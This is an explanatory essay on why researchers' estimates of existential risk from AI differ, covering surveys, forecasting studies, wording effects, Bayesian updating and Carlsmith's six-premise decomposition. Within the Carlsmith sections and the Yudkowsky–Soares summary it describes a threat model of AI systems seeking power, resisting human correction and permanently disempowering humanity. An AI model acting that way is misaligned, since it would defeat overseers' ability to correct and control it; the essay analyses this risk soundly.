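# Disagreement among AI risk researchers: where it comes from, how to check one's own model, and how to settle what can be settled

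## How far apart the estimates are and why they are hard to test

Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) risk study how AI systems could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. The worst outcome they consider is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Many of them give a risk estimate, often called P(doom), which is the probability a person assigns to a stated bad outcome from AI, such as this one, by a stated date. Estimates from people who know the technology well range from near zero to near certainty, and there is no accepted way to find out who is right.

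### The current range

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the estimates of eleven well-known figures. The lowest is less than 0.01%, from Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, and the highest is 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is listed at above 95%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at between 10% and 25%. The list is second-hand and some of it is old. The 20% listed for Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, dates from 2023, when he spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amodei's range is for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization".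 Such an outcome need not mean extinction.

Newer estimates came in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's summary gives the period as "this decade", which is less than half as long. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable figure, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The mathematician Klainerman reports two higher estimates in *Will AI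 kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, has lately described the risk in words rather than numbers. In September he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. By November he saw a "reasonable chance" that the world is six months from a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or from the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), called the idea of an overthrow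 by next May an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover. Most of them expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than months.

Statements like these reach the press because they are striking, so they are a poor guide to what the ordinary researcher thinks. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led surveys of researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The fourth survey collected answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. Its main result, reported by the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), is that researchers gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Across three wordings of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26%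 gave at least 25%. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reads the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, which means a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less.

In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, on a question that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes in full. The median doubled in a year while the mean hardly moved, so the change came mostly from people in the middle and not from higher estimates at the top. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording.

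Both rounds reached only part of the field. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at such venues. All respondents answered before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. The results can also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the 2023 question with a mean of 50.5%. Some participants also object to the question itself. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven later regretted having answered in 2023, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Grace replied that it is important to know how seriously researchers take the risk. Scientific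 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports both views.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answers, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend heavily on how fast the technology moves:

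| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe of this kind would leave most people alive, so it is less severe than extinction. But the definition excludes a loss of human control in which few people die, while AI Impacts includes it. The two sets of numbers therefore can't be compared directly.

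In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

Some experts refuse to give a figure. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60% to 80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and others said people know far too little to estimate it.

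### The models behind the numbers

An opponent can examine an estimate of the danger from AI only by examining the model of AI risk behind it. A model of AI risk is the set of claims, called premises, that a person uses to derive the estimate. The premises are about causes and future events.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares set out one such model in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the summary by International Business Times, they argue that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, that a system that can change its own workings will sooner or later stop acting on the goals its engineers trained it to have, and that engineers cannot inspect what the system plans because they grow neural networks instead of designing them. They conclude that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Because this conclusion is conditional, an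 estimate above 95% also requires the premise that somebody will build such a system with those methods before anyone finds better ones or prevents it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, normal technologies that nonetheless changed a great deal. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. LeCun shares the low estimate but considers "capture and centralized control" of AI the biggest danger, because AI will mediate what people read and see (quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026).

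A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's estimate. For Yudkowsky and Soares, one is surely whether a system keeps the goals of its training as it grows more capable, because their conclusion would lose a main support if they learned that it does. Many important questions about AI are not cruxes in the disagreement over extinction. For example, Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents to the 2024 survey thought AI making false information easier to spread warranted substantial or extreme concern. A worried researcher and a sceptic can both hold that view, so it doesn't explain why they differ on extinction.

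### Probability, odds and Bayes' rule

An AI risk estimate is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects a catastrophe given what they know. It can't be based on a frequency, the way the probability of rolling a six is based on a die showing a six one time in six, because there are no similar planets on which to count catastrophes. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should find a catastrophe about as surprising as drawing the only red ball from a bag of five.

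Where past events can be counted, a forecaster usually starts from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. One measure of how good degrees of belief are is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather service is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days for which it forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

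The same belief can take the form of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is 0.20 / 0.80, or odds of 1 to 4. Odds make it easy to work out how far a new observation should move someone. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person holds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds they should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation leaves the odds unchanged.

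In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, two opposed groups ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20% for the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. In odds, these are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4. If a sceptic and a worried researcher with these estimates see some new behaviour in an AI system, they might agree that it is twice as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The worried researcher's odds would then go to 2 to 4, or 33%, and the sceptic's to 2 to 832, or about 0.24%. Both would have followed Bayes' rule, yet they would be further apart in percentage points than before, and their odds would still differ by a factor of about 208. When two people agree on what an observation means, it multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the gap between their odds stays the same. To close it, they must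 disagree about the likelihood ratio or find something wrong with the priors.

### Why waiting will not settle it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. The question then resolves, meaning it gets a definite answer by its stated criteria. Harford points out that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that all humans will die.

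The estimates are hard to test partly because extinction would happen at most once, and checking a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts. Decades without a catastrophe would also provide little evidence about which estimate is right. Suppose someone in 2026 considers the sceptic's model and the worried researcher's equally credible, and no catastrophe has happened by 2100. That outcome had a probability of 99.88% under the sceptic's model and 80% under the worried researcher's. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.9988, or about 0.8, so even odds become 0.8 to 1, and the probability of the worried researcher's model falls by only six percentage points, from 50% to 44%.

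Extreme estimates are easier to refute. If the worried model's estimate had been 99.9%, the same safe century would all but refute it. Williams's estimate of 70% within three years can be tested sooner, but it applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If governments do regulate, the outcome won't show whether his estimate was right. Many risk estimates have a similar unstated condition, since people who sound an alarm hope that others will act on it.

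Extinction would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, since it is about 167 times as probable at 20% as at 0.12%, but nobody would be left to use that evidence. People can only ever observe that humanity has survived so far. That record can therefore only count against the high estimates, by a little more each year, even if the low estimates are wrong.

Many forecasters' deadlines are also far away. In April and May 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do agree, the median expert's median year for it is 2050. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the median superforecaster's date at 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, requiring a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional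 in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone who thinks the serious danger starts with such systems could see twenty years pass without disaster and count that as no evidence at all.

Past cases don't settle the question either. Machines more capable than people have no close precedent, so the base rate depends on what one compares them with. The danger looks tiny next to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have caused no extinctions, but large if one considers that a species that meets a more capable competitor often does badly. The two sides disagree about which comparison fits AI.

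In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost of their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these estimates, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts policymakers see, do not come from a validated model or method. They add that the numbers' precision lends authority to what may be guesses. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, they write, any sensible reader would ask for the evidence. This is a convincing argument against acting on an unsupported number, but it doesn't favor low estimates, since LeCun's 0.01% has no validated method behind it either.

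Forecasts of smaller, nearer events can be checked. Harford points out that people can observe lesser losses of life and money, and that these might tell us something about larger risks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median forecast of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The question will get a definite answer, but it can test two researchers' models against each other only if the models imply different probabilities. If a sceptic and a worried researcher both expect such an accident, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 when it happens, so by Bayes' rule they will still disagree about extinction almost as much as before.

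## Checking that two estimates answer the same question

Two people answering different questions can give different numbers without holding different beliefs, or the same number despite holding different beliefs. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports two estimates of 10%. Hinton gives 10% to AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. More than 270 experts surveyed by MIT researchers give 10% to AI causing over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds safeguards. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so anyone who gives 10% to extinction should normally give a good deal more to a disaster of at least that size over the same period.

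The experts' figure is hard to interpret. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that researchers asked about 24 categories of risk, and that the experts judged 18 of them each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The chance of at least one such catastrophe must therefore be higher than 10%. The definition of catastrophe also included civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so some of the catastrophes need not kill anyone.

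### What to fix first

Before comparing two estimates, a reader needs to know which outcome and date each one refers to, what conditions each person assumed, and whether the number is the person's overall belief or only what their own model implies.

**The outcome.** "Doom" may mean extinction, a collapse humanity never recovers from, a permanent loss of human control that most people survive, or a future much worse than it could have been. Someone who also counts a lasting AI-run dictatorship will give a higher number than someone who counts only extinction, even if both expect the same events.

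The choice of outcome also affects how far apart two groups appear. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated several dangers and tried to persuade each other. The institute's research director gives the results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For human extinction from any cause by 2100, the experts said 6% and the superforecasters 1%. For the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the experts said 20% and the superforecasters 9%. In odds, the gap shrinks from a factor of about 6 to about 2.5.

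Both estimates need the same **deadline**, because a later one can only raise the probability that something has happened. A person who expects a constant risk of 0.2% a year should answer 2% for the next ten years and 14% for the period to 2100. The length of the period can matter a great deal. Karger reports that two groups whose estimates of AI risk by 2100 were far apart gave close estimates for a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years.

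Estimates may depend on different **conditions**. Some assume that somebody builds very capable AI, that nothing slows its development, or that society does nothing to protect itself. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, but their forecast more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070. IDM reports that when the MIT researchers modelled cost-effective countermeasures, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%.

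To turn a conditional estimate into an unconditional one, a person needs two more numbers, the probability of the condition and the risk if it fails:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the condition holds) × P(the condition holds) + P(catastrophe if it fails) × P(it fails)

**The kind of number.** A person's overall estimate can differ from the one their own model implies, because they may also account for the chance that the model is wrong and for what other informed people think. Suppose someone's argument implies a 40% risk. If they think the argument has a 25% chance of being sound, and otherwise expect a 4% risk, their overall estimate is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 4%, or 13%. They could honestly report either 40% or 13%, so a listener has to ask which one they mean.

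When asked directly in the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. The institute then put the superforecasters' own forecasts of computing costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers can afford to train such a system. The result was about 35%. The superforecasters had not endorsed the rest of the model, and being able to afford such a system is not the same as a jump in output. Even so, either number could be cited as the superforecasters' view.

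### What wording alone does

People's answers can also move when the question hardly changes. The best evidence among researchers comes from the AI Impacts surveys, because its staff gave different wordings to randomly chosen groups. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups' answers must then come from the wording. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, each person who got a direct question about extinction saw only one of three versions. The results are in Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

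| What causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The estimate in the middle row should not be higher than the one in the top row, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The much smaller 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine, though the survey can't show that.

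The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points and did not change the median. Either most respondents expect any such catastrophe to happen within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the limit.

Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. They assumed that high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. They gave "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of only 9%. That assumption should, if anything, have raised the estimate, but having to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes may have lowered it.

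Wording had a much larger effect on when researchers expect human-level AI. The 1,714 people asked when machines would be able to do all tasks put the 50% date at 2047, while the 774 asked about all occupations put it at 2116. In the next survey the two dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio. The dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only those asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

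Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and half gave the event's probability by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, answers in the first format put the 50% date 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away. The format can also determine whether researchers seem to have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers of 49 people surveyed in both 2016 and 2019, whose combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant when they gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03), but not when they gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86).

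Definitions also change between surveys. An earlier survey asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The 2016 survey asked about machines that could do every task better than people and cost less. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) therefore warns that the earlier surveys should be expected to give earlier dates. Definitions affect risk estimates too, because someone who thinks the danger begins with human-level AI will give a much lower risk by 2100 if they expect it in 2116 rather than 2047.

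The largest wording effect comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament. Some college graduates estimated the risk of extinction as a percentage, while others gave it as "1 in X" after seeing examples of such odds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes one of these examples, a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. The median for extinction from any cause was 5% in the percentage version and 1 in 15 million in the other, a factor of 750,000. For extinction from AI, the two answers differed by a factor of almost a million.

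The second version both changed the answer format and added examples, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Either way, it's hard to call 5% or 1 in 15 million the public's belief. Most of these people probably had no settled estimate and made one up from cues in the question.

In a comment on the announcement, an institute employee, speaking personally, said the effect had surprised the team but had probably been weaker in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities. That seems plausible, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Karger says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events.

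When AI researchers were asked about extinction in different wordings, their median answer changed by at most a factor of two. Wording alone can therefore explain a difference between 5% and 10%. The gap between 0.12% and 20% in the institute's 2023 study is far too large to explain that way, unless experts are nearly as sensitive to format as the public.

### Belief and plausibility

Some analysts object to asking for a single probability, however carefully one words the question. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that doing so mixes up randomness and ignorance. His example is judging the next roll of a six-sided die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

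You know that one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls the belief. The three unseen sides might all have stars too, which would make four. The plausibility of a star, which is 1 minus the evidence against it, is therefore 4/6. If you had to state a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due entirely to your not having seen the other three sides, and it would close if you saw them.

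For AI risk, Lohn proposes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't be (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies this to two groups whose estimates were 0.1% and 25%, a factor of 250 apart. The sceptics might hold C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, while the worried group holds C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. These values reproduce both estimates, even though both groups have the same belief in a catastrophe (C). The groups would differ only about the case against catastrophe (N) and how much they don't know (I). He doesn't claim that the groups thought this way, since nobody asked them.

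The example depends on his formula for probability, which leaves out ignorance. If we instead divide the unknown part equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same two sets of numbers give about 25% and 50%, only a factor of two apart. It is therefore risky to infer what a person knows from the probability they state.

Combining experts' answers is harder still, because the result depends on what the rest of each answer represents. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's answer is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, because both have some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined belief falls to about 3% or 4%, depending on how one treats the conflict between them. Lohn considers it an important shortcoming that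 several rules exist and give such different results. He also concedes that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to put numbers on the unknowable.

The main reply is that decision-makers need a number. If a precaution costs one twentieth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the risk is above 5%. A government given only the worried group's bounds in Lohn's example, a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85%, cannot tell whether the risk is above 5%, but it still has to decide whether to act. Karger similarly argues that people in policy debates already rely on forecasts but rarely state their probabilities, which makes it harder to discuss where they disagree.

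Ordinary accuracy scores require a single probability too, so they can't be used on a forecast that says only that an event's probability lies between 1/6 and 4/6. High plausibility can also mislead. A person who knows nothing must assign a plausibility of 100% both to catastrophe and to its absence, so a high value alone is a poor argument for strong measures. Lohn expects that such values may motivate more aggressive policy.

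The two sides are closer than this makes them sound. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. That seems right, because people need a probability to make a decision or score a forecast, and the added answers help two people see whether they interpret the evidence differently or only make different assumptions where it is missing.

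### From 2% and 15% to almost the same estimate

Suppose Anna puts the risk from AI at 2% and Ben puts it at 15%. Both are giving their overall beliefs. Anna's figure is the probability that AI kills everyone by 2050. Ben's is the probability that AI causes extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100, assuming that AGI arrives by then and governments add no safeguards. They agree to both estimate the probability of Ben's outcome by 2100, without his assumptions.

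Anna adds two percentage points for extinction between 2050 and 2100, which brings her estimate to 4%. She adds another four points for a permanent loss of control that people survive, so her answer to the common question is 8%.

Ben thinks the risk with AGI would be 15% if governments didn't add safeguards and 6% if they did, and he considers the two equally likely. His estimate given AGI is therefore 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 6%, or 10.5%. He puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 85% and the risk without it at close to zero, so his overall estimate is 0.85 × 10.5%, or about 9%.

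The estimates differed by a factor of more than seven and are now 8% and 9%. The numbers are invented, and with other numbers the same steps could have widened the gap. Anna and Ben may also still disagree about something that their answers to the common question don't show. If Ben gives 6% to Anna's original question about extinction by 2050, his estimate is three times hers. They then agree about the total danger but have a real disagreement, worth pursuing, about how soon or how deadly it is.

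### Checklist

Both people should write down their answers before seeing the other's, so that neither adjusts the steps to reach agreement.

- Which outcomes count? Does a permanent loss of control count if most people survive?
- By what date?
- Does the estimate assume that someone builds the AI, that nothing slows development, or that society doesn't respond? How likely is each assumption, and what is the risk if it fails?
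- Is the number an overall belief or the output of one's own model?
- Does the answer stay the same as a percentage and as "1 in X"? Is any narrow outcome rated as more probable than a wider one that includes it?
- How strong is the evidence for the outcome, how strong is the evidence against it, and how much is simply unknown?

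## Finding the premises on which two models differ

If two people answer the same question with different probabilities, they must disagree about a premise or about how the premises fit together. To find out where they disagree, they can break the argument for catastrophe into steps, each assign a probability to every step, and compare those instead of their overall estimates.

### Carlsmith's six premises

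*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a much-discussed decomposition to estimate the probability that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. The worry is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to gain power and to stop people from correcting it.

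Carlsmith limits the argument to what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. His premises are:

| Premise | Claim about the period to 2070 | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
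|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Groups of specialised systems may do the same work |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training and testing may remove or expose most power-seeking |
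| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents would warn people first |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain it, since $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future the systems create might be a good one |

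Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The 65% for high-impact failures, for example, applies only to a world in which people can build APS systems, want to build them, and find safe ones much harder to build. The probability that the first four premises are all true is just 13.5%. Multiplying all six gives the estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

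In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note he added to the report gives only the new total, so a reader can't tell which premise he changed his mind about. The six original numbers are out of date, but they are more useful to someone who disagrees with him.

### How much of the gap each premise explains

Suppose a researcher called Clara goes through the same premises and arrives at 30%. Both she and her numbers are invented. Her estimate is 5.84 times Carlsmith's, and because the premises multiply, that factor is the product of six smaller ones, the ratios between her probability and his for each premise. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes it possible to divide the gap among the premises:

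share of a premise = log(Clara's probability / Carlsmith's probability) / log(Clara's estimate / Carlsmith's estimate)

| Premise | Carlsmith | Clara | Ratio | Natural log | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 90% | 1.38 | 0.325 | 18% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | 0.118 | 7% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 80% | 2.00 | 0.693 | 39% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 75% | 1.15 | 0.143 | 8% |
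| Disempowerment | 40% | 65% | 1.63 | 0.486 | 28% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| All six | 5.1% | 30.0% | 5.84 | 1.765 | 100% |

Subtracting the percentages would be misleading. Clara and Carlsmith differ by 25 points on both timelines and disempowerment, but disempowerment explains about one and a half times as much of the gap as timelines do, because going from 40% to 65% is a larger relative increase than going from 65% to 90%.

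Carlsmith and Clara should start with alignment difficulty. If they both became certain that the premise is true, Carlsmith's estimate would rise to 13% and Clara's to 38%, so hers would be 2.9 times his instead of 5.8 times. If they both became certain that it is false, neither would have much reason left to expect this kind of catastrophe.

A share can also be negative, when the more worried person gives a premise the lower probability, so that settling it would widen the gap. The method works badly when both estimates are close to 100%. If two people put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and 99%, those estimates differ by a factor of only 1.1, but their chances of survival, 10% and 1%, differ by a factor of ten, so they should decompose the chance of survival instead.

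### What Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and give their own numbers, and published twelve of the reviews. The reviewers' estimates of catastrophe by 2070 run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Four of them appear here beside Carlsmith:

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
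|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Aschenbrenner's estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet they give the same numbers for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. By the logarithm method, timelines account for 42% of the gap, disempowerment for 30% and catastrophe for 28%. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, and he thought any they failed to correct would probably have values close to the intended ones. New evidence about how hard alignment is would change both estimates by the same factor, so Aschenbrenner's would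 still be a tenth of Carlsmith's.

Two people who agree on an estimate may disagree once evidence comes in, if their models differ. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel have nearly the same estimate, but Garfinkel is much more optimistic about alignment and somewhat less optimistic about stopping a failure once it has happened. If both learned that alignment is as hard as the premise claims, Aschenbrenner's estimate would rise to 1.3% and Garfinkel's to 2.7%.

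Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for 84% of the gap between Thorstad and Carlsmith. Thorstad wanted more argument in support of the claim that AI systems would seek power, and he doubted that a loss of human power would be permanent.

The premises are loose enough that people can read them differently. An anonymous computer scientist gave the catastrophe premise a probability far below 0.1%, while most reviewers gave it at least 70%. The published summary notes that this reviewer may have misunderstood the premise.

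Decomposition also works less well on groups. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. Their medians were 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe, and their median for the whole argument was 1%. Those three medians multiply to 0.5%, so the product of all the premises would be below the group's overall median even if the group had been certain of the first three. The medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median for the whole argument, because a different person may be in the middle on each question.

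### Whether a chain of premises distorts the estimate

Some critics think multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes estimates too low, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith himself lists three ways this could happen.

When people estimate the probability of a premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that three premises each have an 80% chance of being true if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Someone who judges each premise by itself will assign 50% to each and multiply to get 12.5%. But if the first premise is true, alignment is probably hard, so the probability of the second rises to 68%, and that of the third, given the first two, rises to 76%. The correct product is 26%, more than twice as high.

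A commenter on Carlsmith's forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* described a similar problem with estimates of success. Most of the uncertainty may be about how hard and how competently people try, which affects every step. If so, it is better to estimate effort and competence directly.

The number of premises may itself affect the result. If someone never gives a premise more than 90%, even when it is certain, three certain premises will yield 73%, six will yield 53% and ten will yield 35%. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his six-premise argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. He admits the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

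The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his product is a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the forum discussion, he doubted that they make up more than half of the total risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his estimate.

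One reviewer, Nate Soares, objected in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the argument had its structure backwards, because survival requires many things to go right and catastrophe can come about in many ways. His own estimate was above 77%, which he reached in three steps, with 85% for timelines, 95% for alignment difficulty and 95% for the rest. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, made the related point that getting through one dangerous period isn't enough, so people should ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely.

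The arithmetic supports Soares if the routes to catastrophe are independent. With three independent routes of 5% each, the total risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. But routes to an AI catastrophe usually share causes. A government that could prevent one of them might well prevent the others, in which case the total risk depends mostly on how good the government is.

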